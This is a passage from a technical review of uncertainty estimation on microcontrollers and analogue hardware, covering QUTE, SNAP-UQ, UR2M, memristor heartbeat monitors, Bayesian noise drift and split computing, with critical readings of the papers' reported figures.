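Most microcontrollers are too slow to draw many samples, and a deep ensemble also needs storage for several networks. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2025) gets an ensemble's predictions from one network in one pass, and tests this on two boards. The smaller board has 256 KB of flash memory for the program and weights, 64 KB of RAM for intermediate values, and an 80 MHz processor that typically draws 25 milliwatts. The larger has 2 MB of flash, 512 KB of RAM and a 216 MHz processor.

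### From early exits to output heads

An older design, the early-exit ensemble, averages the predictions from a network's early exits with its final prediction. It needs only one pass, but the early exits work with cruder features. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, exits after the first and second of three stages were right 60% and 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the final output. Designers add large fully connected layers to the exits to raise their accuracy, which added 397,000 parameters in this network, while QUTE adds about 8,200.

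QUTE saves this memory by putting all its extra outputs, or heads, at the end of the network, where the features are best. However, heads that read the same features tend to learn the same prediction, and averaging identical predictions achieves nothing. QUTE uses early exits during training to keep the heads different. It pairs each head with one early exit and gives both a small convolutional layer of the same shape. Training then repeats four steps:

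1. Copy the small layer's weights from each early exit into its paired head.
2. Run a batch of training examples and add up the errors of the exits, the heads and the original output. The first head's error counts three times as much as the original output's, and each further head's weight is 0.5 higher.
3. Adjust all the weights in the network to reduce this total.
4. Before the next batch, overwrite the small layer in each head with the early exit's new weights.

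The shared network therefore learns to work with heads whose filters come from different depths. For the last tenth of training, its weights stay fixed while the heads continue to learn. The engineers then delete the early exits and the original output, which tends to be overconfident. The device runs the shared network once, applies the remaining heads and averages their predictions.

The networks small enough for the microcontrollers have only two heads each. The deep ensemble they are compared with also has two members, and Monte Carlo dropout uses two runs, far fewer than the 20 or 100 in the Bayesian experiments.

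### Size and speed on the boards

Ghanathe and Wilton measured program size and latency on the smaller board for three tasks: recognising ten spoken words, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and reading MNIST digits.

| Method | Spoken words | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.8 KB, 160.7 ms | 187.5 KB, 291.2 ms | 100.3 KB, 5.0 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 111.3 KB, 321.2 ms | does not fit | 109.3 KB, 9.3 ms |
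| Early-exit ensemble | 157.7 KB, 376.3 ms | does not fit | 113.5 KB, 23.7 ms |
| QUTE | 93.0 KB, 173.1 ms | 201.0 KB, 298.1 ms | 108.2 KB, 5.8 ms |

QUTE needs little more memory than the plain network. For CIFAR-10, it is the only ensemble that fits in the microcontroller's flash, although the deep ensemble is only 1.9 KB too large, less than 1% of the flash. The early-exit ensemble is 270 KB too large. On MNIST, a second complete network takes hardly more memory than QUTE's heads, because both networks share the program code, which is four times the size of the weights.

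On the larger board, where everything fits, QUTE took 31% less time than the early-exit ensemble on average, with a reduction of 53% on spoken words and 9% on CIFAR-10. It took about half as long as the deep ensemble. Ghanathe and Wilton also report that QUTE's models were 58% smaller than the early-exit ensemble's and 26% smaller than the deep ensemble's. The difference was less for the complete programs. On the two tasks, QUTE's were 18% and 52% smaller than the early-exit ensemble's, and 7% and 16% smaller than the deep ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was right 88% of the time and QUTE 85%, although Ghanathe and Wilton describe QUTE's accuracy as equal to that of both ensembles.

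Ghanathe and Wilton report accuracy, program size and latency for the boards, but no uncertainty scores measured there. The following three tests therefore do not show what uncertainty scores the compiled programs would produce.

### Calibration

Ghanathe and Wilton measure calibration mainly by negative log-likelihood, the penalty that engineers minimise in temperature scaling. On MNIST, QUTE scored lowest, at 0.199, compared with 0.227 for the deep ensemble and 0.292 for the plain network. QUTE and the deep ensemble were practically equal on spoken words, but the deep ensemble did better on CIFAR-10, with 0.365 against QUTE's 0.428.

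The ranking by ECE is different. On MNIST, the ECE was 0.014 for the plain network and 0.026 for QUTE. Ghanathe and Wilton give ECE less weight because it depends on the choice of bins and most predictions fall into the few highest-confidence bins. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the ECE was 0.28 for QUTE and 0.03 for the early-exit ensemble. QUTE's advantage in calibration is therefore limited to the smallest networks.

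Temperature scaling adds almost no overhead and nearly matched QUTE on MNIST, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.203. However, the plain network's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was higher in this comparison (0.937 instead of 0.910). Scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so the scaled network was probably a different one, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from scaling.

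### Detecting individual failures

Ghanathe and Wilton tested how well each method's score picks out two kinds of failure. One test compared correct predictions with wrong ones, on both clean and corrupted images. The other compared correct predictions with unfamiliar images, again FashionMNIST clothing for the digit network and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network. The results are AUROCs:

| Method | Wrong digits | Clothing | Wrong CIFAR-10 labels | House numbers |
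|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| HYDRA | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| G-ODIN | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| QUTE | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The plain network's AUROC of 0.07 for clothing is far below chance. In about 93% of comparisons, the network was more confident about a piece of clothing than about a digit it had read correctly. At that AUROC, a gate that accepts 80% of the correctly read digits can reject at most about 9% of the clothing, however the scores are distributed. Reversing the score would not fix this, because the gate would then catch the clothing but let through the misread digits, which the original score ranks in the right direction with an AUROC of 0.75.

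A digit classifier can avoid this failure, since the ordinary network in Klein's results separated clean digits from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. Engineers have to test the network they plan to deploy because results from another network trained on the same digits could be badly misleading.

QUTE and the early-exit ensemble repair most of the damage on clothing equally well. HYDRA has the same heads as QUTE but trains them to imitate the members of a full ensemble. It scored lower, which suggests that copying weights from early exits works better for heads this small. G-ODIN, a specialised detector for unfamiliar inputs, was the best method on house numbers but did worse than chance on clothing. Training it for 30 more passes through the data improved the clothing result by 55%, so some of these differences may come from how long each network trained.

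The spoken-word results are harder to use because, for all seven methods, the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions is identical to the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar words, to two decimal places. Seven matches between different tests are unlikely, so one set of values may have been copied by mistake.

### Detecting a drop in accuracy

The third test evaluates a monitor meant to detect lasting problems, such as a fogged lens. Without using labels, the monitor averages the network's confidence over the last 100 inputs and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

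To score the alarms, Ghanathe and Wilton used labelled test data to identify when accuracy had really dropped. They first ran each network on clean data and calculated its accuracy in every window of 100 inputs, which gave a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. They then counted a window as an accuracy drop if

accuracy in the window ≤ *μ* − 3*σ*

The margin of three standard deviations keeps most random variation from counting as a drop. If window accuracies followed a Gaussian distribution, only about one clean window in 740 would fall below the limit. For a network that is right 94% of the time, with independent errors, the standard deviation over 100 inputs is about 2.4 percentage points. The limit is then about 87%, so a window counts as a drop only if it contains at least 14 errors, compared with the usual 6. Even if the error rate doubled permanently, a typical window would contain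 12 errors and would not count as a drop.

An alarm based on average confidence over a window of images cannot determine whether to act on a single prediction. Suppose the average is 0.95 and one image arrives with a confidence of 0.30. The average falls by less than 0.01, no alarm sounds, and the system acts on that image. The alarm is also late when every new image is bad. If fog lowers the confidence of each new image from 0.95 to 0.60, the average does not cross an alarm threshold of 0.80 until the 43rd foggy image. Even after the alarm sounds, many individual predictions may still be right. The alarm is useful for deciding when to take a device out of service or call an engineer, but the device needs a separate check on each prediction.

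Ghanathe and Wilton scored the monitors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that coincide with a real drop, and recall is the share of real drops that trigger an alarm. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect monitor scores 1. On corrupted MNIST, QUTE and the early-exit ensemble tied for the best score, 0.63. The deep ensemble scored 0.55, the plain network 0.54 and dropout 0.45. On corrupted speech, QUTE scored highest, at 0.61.

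Even the best monitor would therefore raise many false alarms. An uninformative monitor's score would roughly equal the share of windows with a real drop, but Ghanathe and Wilton do not report that share. Half of each test stream was corrupted, so the share could be as high as about 0.5, and 0.63 may be only a modest improvement. On CIFAR-10, QUTE's score rose from 0.30 for the mildest corruptions to 0.78 for the most severe. Each network also had its own *μ* and *σ*, so the drops to be detected could differ between methods.

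Copying the weights seems to help here. Ghanathe and Wilton trained QUTE's architecture without the copying and applied temperature scaling instead. On foggy digits, this version had a median confidence of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for normal QUTE. It was also a worse monitor on corrupted MNIST, where it scored 0.52 compared with QUTE's 0.63, even though it was well calibrated on clean digits and had a slightly better negative log-likelihood on them than QUTE.

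### Dropout and network size

On MNIST, dropout with 10% of the units off lowered the network's F1 score from 0.910 to 0.886 and raised its ECE from 0.014 to 0.071. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, it improved both measures. Ghanathe and Wilton attribute the MNIST losses to reduced capacity, and a tiny network does have few units to spare. But dropout also averaged only two runs, which left more random error in its predictions. More runs might have recovered some of the quality, but the extra time would rarely be practical on a microcontroller.

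Large networks have a different problem. Ghanathe and Wilton trained four ResNets of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs so corrupted that accuracy fell to 20–27%.

| Residual stacks | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.03 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.03 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.04 | 27% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.06 | 25% | 0.43 |

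The largest network was the most accurate on clean photographs and by far the most overconfident on corrupted ones. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on corrupted photographs was about 68%, while its accuracy was 25%. Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that overconfidence decreases as networks shrink. Their results support only the narrower claim that the largest network is more overconfident than the other three, which have almost the same ECE. The smallest is slightly worse than the next two. Each size has only one result, so the jump at four stacks could be partly due to that particular training run.

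Which network loses more confidence also depends on the type of corruption. Fog reduced the smallest network's average confidence by 30% and the largest network's by only 11%, while random noise reduced them by 7% and 13%. QUTE's confidence fell by 25% in fog and 20% in noise, which fits the idea that its heads combine the behaviour of shallow and deep networks.

The number of useful heads is limited because every exit and head affects the shared weights during training. On the larger MobileNetV2 network, the negative log-likelihood improved up to eight heads but was slightly worse with ten. Ghanathe and Wilton also warn that a small network may be too shallow for the ensemble a safety-critical application needs.

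### SNAP-UQ and surprising activations

All the scores so far, except G-ODIN's, come from the final predictions, which can stay confident even when the earlier layers are behaving abnormally. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, measure that abnormal behaviour inside the network. At two points, a small predictor takes a compressed version of one layer's activations and predicts the next layer's. For each of the *d* values in the next layer, it gives a mean *μ*ᵢ and a standard deviation *σ*ᵢ. The device compares these with the actual activations *a*ᵢ:

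*e* = (1/*d*) Σᵢ ((*a*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)²

If the predictor expects 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the activation is 3.5, the difference is three standard deviations and adds 9 to the sum. On familiar inputs, *e* should average about 1. The device averages the results from the two points. A fitted curve then converts this average, usually together with the softmax confidence, into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.

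SNAP-UQ's predictors learn without labels, but engineers need labelled examples, including corrupted or unfamiliar ones, to fit the curve. SNAP-UQ may therefore work less well on a type of fault that the engineers did not include. TCUQ, another microcontroller method, sets its threshold without labels.

Lamaakal and colleagues argue that ranking inputs by this score gives the same order as ranking them by how likely their activations are under the predictor's model. This is true only if the standard deviations are the same for every input, but the predictor calculates new ones for each. If it predicts very large standard deviations for an unfamiliar input, dividing by them makes that input look unsurprising.

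The reported results are slightly better than QUTE's, with an AUROC of 0.90 for misclassified digits and 0.86 for clothing. On corrupted MNIST, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.66, and the median delay before detecting an accuracy drop was 24 inputs, compared with 31 for the early-exit ensemble. On corrupted speech, the delay was 41 one-second recordings.

The comparison is open to doubt because all 42 AUROC values for the seven rival methods are identical to those in Ghanathe and Wilton's paper. Lamaakal and colleagues state that every method used the same underlying networks, but their MNIST network was 99% accurate on clean digits, while Ghanathe and Wilton's plain network was about 91% accurate. If the rival values come from the earlier paper, SNAP-UQ's small lead could come from a better classifier.

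Lamaakal and colleagues measured flash, RAM, latency and energy on boards, and these figures also raise questions. For CIFAR-10 on their smaller board, SNAP-UQ took 178 milliseconds and the plain network took 260, even though SNAP-UQ runs both the network and the predictors. According to a note in the paper, the plain version also calculates entropy, and the SNAP-UQ version uses 8-bit arithmetic with merged operations. By the paper's own estimate, entropy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so the saving presumably comes from the arithmetic and merged operations, which would speed up the plain network too. On spoken words, a deep ensemble of at least three networks supposedly took only 70 milliseconds, against 60 for a single network, whereas Ghanathe and Wilton found that two networks took twice as long as one. Someone else should repeat these measurements before engineers rely on them.

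### UR2M and predicted evidence

Jia, Kwon and colleagues, in *UR2M*, use evidential learning, in which a network predicts how much evidence it has for each answer. Their system detects events in recordings from wearable sensors, such as chewing or an abnormal heartbeat. For each event, the network outputs two numbers, *α* for evidence that the event is happening and *β* for evidence that it is not. The probability of the event and the uncertainty are

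*p* = *α* / (*α* + *β*) and *u* = 2 / (*α* + *β*)

When *α* and *β* are both 1, the network has no evidence, so *p* is 0.5 and *u* is 1. When both are 100, the network has plenty of evidence but it conflicts, so *p* is still 0.5 and *u* is only 0.01. In principle, one pass can therefore distinguish ignorance from ambiguity, which otherwise requires several predictions.

The main objection is that training may not teach the network how much evidence to assign. *A Cascade Framework for On-Device Uncertainty-Aware Event Detection on Microcontrollers* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, gives a training penalty that reduces to −log *p* when the event occurs and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. This penalty depends only on the ratio of *α* to *β*, so a network that outputs 1 and 1 gets the same penalty as one that outputs 100 and 100, although the first output represents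 complete uncertainty and the second almost none.

The original version adds a term that favours lower evidence, with a weight that the designers choose. The size of *u* depends partly on this weight, so an uncertainty of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of error. Engineers need labelled data to measure the error rate at a given threshold. The training also includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it does not directly train the network to output low evidence for them.

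Lamaakal and colleagues warn that evidential outputs can be unstable without careful regularisation. Ghanathe and Wilton point out that prior networks, a related method, need unfamiliar examples during training, which engineers often cannot get. Posterior networks, also related, avoid this requirement but often lose accuracy. On MNIST, they needed 50% more training to overtake the plain network.

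The microcontroller code may also divide by zero. The theory requires *α* and *β* to be at least 1, but Jia and colleagues describe a sequence in which the device sets negative outputs to zero, adds the two values and divides 2 by the sum. When the network has found no evidence, both outputs are zero and so is the sum. Adding 1 to each output would prevent this, but the published sequence does not include that step.

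UR2M divides its network into shallow, medium and deep stages, and saves time by stopping after the shallow or medium stage if *u* is below a threshold. Jia and colleagues compared its memory use, latency and energy use with those of a deep ensemble of five networks on two boards. On the smaller board, which has 512 KB of flash and 128 KB of RAM, the ensemble took 717 milliseconds per input and UR2M took as little as 83, making it up to 8.64 times faster. The ensemble used 116.0 millijoules of energy and 280 KB of flash, compared with 13.9 millijoules and 142 KB for UR2M.

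The 83-millisecond figure is for the loosest threshold, which lets processing stop after the shallow stage. On in-ear recordings of activities such as chewing and walking, the shallow stage was right 83% of the time and the deep stage 91%. Without early stopping, UR2M was about 4.56 times faster than the ensemble, roughly the speedup expected from running one network instead of five.

Jia and colleagues saved some of the memory by removing unused parts of the software library, which cut its core from 122 KB to 32 KB. They did this for every method they compared. If Ghanathe and Wilton's software had similar unused code, removing it could have made room for the deep ensemble that was 1.9 KB too large, though the ensemble would still have taken twice as long to run as one network.

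The evidence for UR2M's uncertainty estimates is weaker than the evidence for its speed. Its best negative log-likelihood was 0.53, against 0.65 for a method that averages predictions over slightly altered copies of the input. That is an 18% reduction, although Jia and colleagues report 22%. UR2M roughly matched the deep ensemble on calibration, but neither paper gives an AUROC for detecting wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs. The test with damaged signals consists of eight outputs for a chewing recording. The only wrong output had the maximum uncertainty of 1.0, but the correct ones ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in the extended version that this is not a quantitative test.

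Jia and colleagues suggest a strict threshold, such as 0.05, for detecting heart attacks. But the threshold in UR2M only decides whether to run the next stage, much as other systems use an early exit to decide what to send to a server. The deep stage always gives an answer, however uncertain it is. A safety gate would need a second threshold after that stage and a fallback for the inputs it rejects. Engineers would also have to set this second threshold on the 8-bit version of the network. Jia and colleagues found that rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy by at most 1%, but they left its effect on calibration to future work.

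## A heartbeat monitor built on analogue memory

A memristor is a memory element that can be set to a high or low resistance with voltage pulses and keeps that setting without power. *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (Ballet, Romdhane and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every heartbeat with a memristor chip and runs a neural network on a separate processor for the suspicious ones. Like UR2M, it starts with a stage that uses little energy and runs a more demanding one only when needed. The chip uses about 2 nanojoules per heartbeat, while waking the processor and running its network takes 3,200 nanojoules.

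The chip wakes the processor in three cases:

- It predicts an abnormal beat.
- The normal class ties with an abnormal class for the best score.
- The output is invalid because at least one class has a probability of exactly zero. The stored model contains no zeros, so this indicates a hardware or numerical fault.

In all other cases, the system records the beat as normal and does not check it again. The chip's most dangerous error is therefore to classify an abnormal beat as normal with high confidence.

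### Adding up log-likelihoods

The chip distinguishes four classes: normal beats, paced beats (triggered by a pacemaker), and left and right bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal is delayed or blocked on one side of the heart. For each beat, it receives the strength of the heart signal at four frequencies, each rounded to one of eight levels. Ballet and colleagues used training data to estimate how often each level occurs in each class. The chip stores these estimates, called likelihoods, in 16 memristor arrays, one for each combination of class and signal frequency.

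If the classes are equally common and the features are independent within each class, the probability of a class is proportional to the product of its four likelihoods. The chip stores logarithms, so it can add instead of multiplying. An 8-bit integer *n* stands for the likelihood

*p* ≈ 0.15^(*n*/16)

Each increase of 1 in *n* lowers the likelihood by about 11%, and the monitor picks the class with the lowest total. In an invented example, the normal class has the integers 12, 20, 9 and 15, and right bundle branch block has 14, 18, 10 and 14. The two classes tie at 56, so the processor wakes.

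If the normal class's first integer were 11, its total would be 55 and the system would record the beat as normal. But a lead of one step gives normal a probability of only about 53%, against 47% for the block, ignoring the other two classes. Rounding can shift each stored integer by half a step, so the difference between two totals can be wrong by up to four steps, which is much more than the one-step lead.

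A wider margin would be safer. If the processor also woke whenever an abnormal class was within ten steps of normal, it would check every beat with less than about a 77% chance of being normal rather than in the most likely abnormal class. Ballet and colleagues suggest adjustable thresholds as future work. The percentages also depend on the assumption that signal strengths at different frequencies of one heartbeat are independent. They may well rise and fall together, in which case the chip counts some evidence twice and its scores are too far apart.

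### What the tie test adds

The test set contained 800 beats from each class. At normal operating voltages, the percentages that Ballet and colleagues report correspond to roughly these numbers of beats:

| | Abnormal beats (2,400) | Normal beats (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Wake the processor through an abnormal prediction | 98.3% (2,359) | 1.88% (15) |
| Wake it through a tie or invalid output | 1.5% (36) | 0 |
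| Recorded as normal without a second check | 0.2% (5) | 98.1% (785) |

Without the tests for ties and invalid outputs, the system would have missed about 41 abnormal beats, or 1.7%. The tests caught 36 of them and never woke the processor for a normal beat. However, the 36 catches may not be independent, because a few input patterns could account for all of them. With four features at eight levels each, the chip can receive only 4,096 different inputs, so many heartbeats produce the same input.

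Ballet and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 for the chip alone and 0.99 for the complete system, averaged over the three abnormal classes. Part of this improvement comes from the neural network correcting which abnormal class a beat was assigned to, which matters less for safety than catching a missed beat. The complete system still misclassified 16 of the right-bundle-branch beats, or about 2%. Only about five abnormal beats of any kind had failed to wake the processor, so the network itself made most of these errors.

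These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work on a new patient. Ballet and colleagues split the data at random by heartbeat, so beats from one person could be in both the training and test sets. They present the test as a way to compare operating conditions, not as a clinical evaluation. They also computed the features off the chip, from segments centred on heartbeats already marked in the database. A real monitor would have to detect the beats itself, and the chip cannot flag a beat that goes undetected.

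The test also included no unfamiliar arrhythmias. An unknown type of beat would wake the processor only if it resembled a known abnormal class, produced a tie or caused an invalid output. Even then, the network could only give it one of the same four labels.

### Lower voltage and weaker programming

Ballet and colleagues then deliberately made the chip less reliable. In one run, they reduced a voltage used to program the memristors from 2.4 to 1.5 volts, which made the high and low resistances harder to tell apart. In another, they cut the chip's supply voltage from 1.2 to 0.8 volts, which made the stored values harder to read.

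| Condition | F1, chip alone | F1, complete system | Normal beats that wake the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.88% |
| Weaker programming | 0.64 | 0.98 | 22.5% |
| Lower supply voltage | 0.73 | 0.99 | 77.3% |

The complete system stayed accurate because the chip woke the processor far more often. At the lower supply voltage, ties and invalid outputs caused almost all of the additional wake-ups. Across all the voltage combinations tested, the complete system's F1 score stayed between 0.94 and 1.00, while the chip alone scored as low as 0.02.

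The system can miss abnormal beats even with a high F1 score. If every abnormal label it gives is correct, an average F1 of 0.98 could mean that about 4% of abnormal beats were recorded as normal, twenty times the nominal rate. For an F1 of 0.94, the lowest in the sweep, the limit is about 11%. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower, but a safety case would need the count of missed beats for each condition.

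Memory errors do not always lead to a wake-up. If the highest bit of a stored integer flips from 0 to 1, the integer rises by 128 and the likelihood falls by a factor of about four million. If this happens to a value for the correct abnormal class, the normal class can win by a wide margin, with no tie. *The Logarithmic Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (Turck, Harabi and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier chip on which this one is based and reports simulations in which logarithmic storage was more sensitive to flipped bits than ordinary storage. To prevent errors, both chips store each bit in a pair of memristors and compare the two.

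The earlier chip classified sleep stages with 72% accuracy at 1.2 volts and kept that accuracy at 0.8 volts without recalibration. At 0.8 volts, the heartbeat chip woke the processor for most normal beats. The chips had different tasks and programming voltages, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but engineers evidently cannot assume that a safe voltage for one chip is safe for another.

The chip has only 4,096 possible inputs, so a device could run them all and compare the chip's answers with the software model's. Few neural networks are small enough to test this completely. At 2 nanojoules per input, the chip would need about 8 microjoules, less than three wake-ups use, plus the energy for checking the answers. Repeating the test at different temperatures and after months of use would show exactly which inputs now gave different answers.

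The energy saving depends on how often inputs arrive. Ballet and colleagues combined measurements from the chip with simulations of the processor and its support circuits. With an input every 2 milliseconds, and 1% of inputs abnormal, the system used 34 times less energy than running the network on every input. At one input per second, which is closer to a heart rate, it used at best 2.4 times less, because the support circuits use 2.9 microwatts continuously. At the nominal settings, about two-thirds of the wake-ups would be for normal beats.

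### Networks that take their randomness from the chip

The heartbeat chip tolerates imperfect memory, but its arithmetic is digital and involves no random sampling. Other designers use such imperfections as a source of randomness for Bayesian neural networks.

*Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses 75 arrays of 1,024 memristors to classify nine types of arrhythmia. The researchers programmed several copies of a network, which differed slightly because memristors vary when programmed, and compared the copies' predictions. A memristor's average conductance and its variability are physically linked, so the researchers stored each weight as the difference between two memristors' conductances and trained the network to use only distributions that the hardware could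 produce.

*A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for drones that search for missing people. Each random-number cell contains 16 ferroelectric transistors, which keep their programmed state without power. Engineers program them once into a random mixture of states. For each draw, the circuit selects eight of the 16 and adds their currents. Enciso and colleagues count 12,870 possible selections, but the circuit they describe only exchanges transistors within fixed groups of four, which allows at most 1,296. Reprogramming the transistors before each draw would provide fresh randomness but wear them out. Based on the paper's measurements, the output range would halve within 30,000 cycles.

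Enciso and colleagues measured individual transistors and simulated the rest, including a person detector whose last layer is Bayesian. They compared an ordinary detector with two Bayesian versions, one using ideal Gaussian noise and the other the distribution from the measured transistors. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, where risk here means the chance of missing a person. Lower is better for all three measures:

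| Detector | Area under risk-coverage curve | Average calibration error | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.183 |
| Bayesian, ideal noise | 0.225 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| Bayesian, transistor noise | 0.224 | 0.025 | 0.126 |

The transistor noise made little difference. The change in the first measure is a deterioration in the paper's text but an improvement of the same size in its table. Fogging the images artificially had a much greater effect. With transistor noise included, it raised the average calibration error from 0.025 to 0.170.

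In *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence*, Pei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a memory that returns a new random sample each time the processor reads a weight, and they test it in a simulator. With 8-bit means and 4-bit standard deviations, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 88.93% to 88.91%, but its ECE rose from 3.1% to 3.7%. They report no AUROC, which would show whether the ranking also got worse. One version of the memory takes its randomness from fluctuations in the supply voltage, and these may differ between a laboratory power supply and a battery.

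The noise does not have to be exactly Gaussian. In *Analog Bayesian neural networks are insensitive to the shape of the weight*, Patel, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained networks with Gaussian noise, then replaced it with noise of the same mean and variance from either a magnetic memory device or a distribution with two peaks. The predictions and their uncertainty were almost identical in a simple regression task and in estimating people's ages from photographs. Each unit adds up many weights, and the sum of many independent random values is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. The result comes from simulations and requires wide enough layers. It also assumes that the weights vary independently, which designers would need to check in chips that share one selection circuit among many cells.

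### Temperature, ageing and differences between chips

If only the mean and variance matter, the danger is that one of them drifts. In *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine*, Davis, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured such a drift in a chip for screening skin lesions at home. The chip produces random pulses from small differences between transistors, and the width of each pulse sets the random part of a weight.

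| Temperature | Standard deviation of the pulses | Match with a Gaussian shape (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 1.04 ns | 0.977 |
| 40 °C | 0.98 ns | 0.979 |
| 50 °C | 0.80 ns | 0.980 |
| 60 °C | 0.72 ns | 0.980 |

The distribution's shape hardly changed, but its standard deviation fell by 31%. The shape measure cannot detect the drop because it stays the same when a distribution shifts, narrows or widens.

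When the runs differ only slightly, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the weights, so a 31% lower standard deviation cuts it by about half. A gate that rejects inputs with mutual information above 0.08 would reject an unfamiliar lesion that scores 0.10 at 23 °C, but accept it at 60 °C, where it would score about 0.05. At 40 °C, a more likely temperature for a home device, the lesion would score about 0.09 and the gate would still reject it.

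Lowering the supply voltage from 1.0 to 0.9 volts had the opposite effect. It raised the standard deviation to 1.71 nanoseconds, which would make the gate reject more inputs. Davis and colleagues can correct such changes by adjusting two control voltages for the whole chip. They call the design "calibration-free" because it needs no separate correction for each cell, but a device would still have to detect the drift and make this adjustment.

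The direction of the drift depends on the source of the noise. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the standard formula for thermal noise in a resistor, in which the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of the absolute temperature. It rises by about 6% between 23 and 60 °C, compared with the 31% decrease in the skin-lesion chip. A temperature correction developed for one chip could therefore make another worse.

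Drift in the mean can affect the predictions as well as the uncertainty. In the search-and-rescue engine, the summed current averages 10.1 microamps with a standard deviation of 0.993. Enciso and colleagues measure each cell's average once and subtract it by adjusting the stored weight. They note that the average depends on temperature but do not report by how much. If warming raised all the currents by 10%, the stored correction would be wrong by about one standard deviation. In simulations of the skin-lesion task, Davis and colleagues found that an offset of about one standard deviation reduced accuracy by up to 14%.

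Chips of the same design also differ from each other. Davis and colleagues tested the noise on 50 chips, and the worst cell had a Gaussian match of 0.906. They argue that the noise averages zero because each draw compares one transistor from each of two identical banks. This is true on average over many cells, but each bank has only seven transistors, and their differences are fixed. If the transistors vary independently, the typical cell will have a permanent offset of about 40% of its noise's standard deviation, which the shape measure would not detect either.

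There is less evidence about ageing. Davis and colleagues simulated it by shifting the transistors' switching voltages by up to 10%, and the Gaussian match fell only from 0.977 to 0.975. They expect ageing to change the variance too, but rely on adjusting the control voltages to correct this. Enciso and colleagues did not include ageing or the disturbance caused by repeated reading in their accuracy tests. Bonnet and colleagues found that changes in conductance over time only slightly altered the range of distributions their devices could provide. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) reports simulations of an ordinary network for spacecraft guidance, in which drift in phase-change memory, another type of analogue memory, made performance 1.4 to 1.6 times worse after 24 hours.

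Davis and colleagues measured how temperature affects the noise, but not how it affects calibration, error ranking or the share of wrong answers a gate accepts. Enciso and colleagues did not measure these effects on a complete chip, and Ballet and colleagues did not test their heartbeat monitor at different temperatures or after ageing.

Problems may also be easier to detect in one kind of hardware than in the other. When the heartbeat chip became unreliable at low voltage, it woke the processor more often, which a device can log without labels. When the skin-lesion chip warms up, its uncertainty scores should fall, so the gate would refer fewer cases and the log would look as if the inputs had become easier. A device with this kind of chip needs to measure the noise directly. Each cell in the skin-lesion chip has only 49 transistor pairs for each of its two types of pulse, so the device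 could periodically step through all of them, calculate their mean and standard deviation, and stop using the gate if either had changed too much.

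## Image classifiers split between a device and a server

The heartbeat monitor runs a larger network on the same device when a beat looks suspicious, but a phone or vehicle computer can send difficult inputs to a server. In split computing, the device runs the first layers of a network and an early exit. If the exit's confidence is below a threshold, the device sends the features computed so far to the server, which runs the remaining layers. The confidence of the early exit, which QUTE used only to help train an ensemble, therefore determines which inputs get the better model.

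Sending features can take longer than sending the original image. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels is 3,072 bytes. If the first layer turns it into 64 maps of 16 × 16 values in FP32, the features occupy 65,536 bytes. Over a Wi-Fi link of 18.8 megabits per second, the image would take 1.3 milliseconds to send and the features would take 28 milliseconds. Designers can compress the features or split the network at a later layer with smaller outputs, which requires more computation on the device.

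### Overconfident exits

Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2020), in *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks*, studied what happens when the exit is overconfident. They tested B-AlexNet, an early image classifier with an added exit, on CIFAR-10. The device ran only the first convolutional layer and the exit. They used the confidence threshold as an accuracy target, so at a threshold of 0.85, the exit should be right on at least 85% of the images it keeps. A calibrated exit exceeds this target because every image it keeps has a confidence above 0.85.

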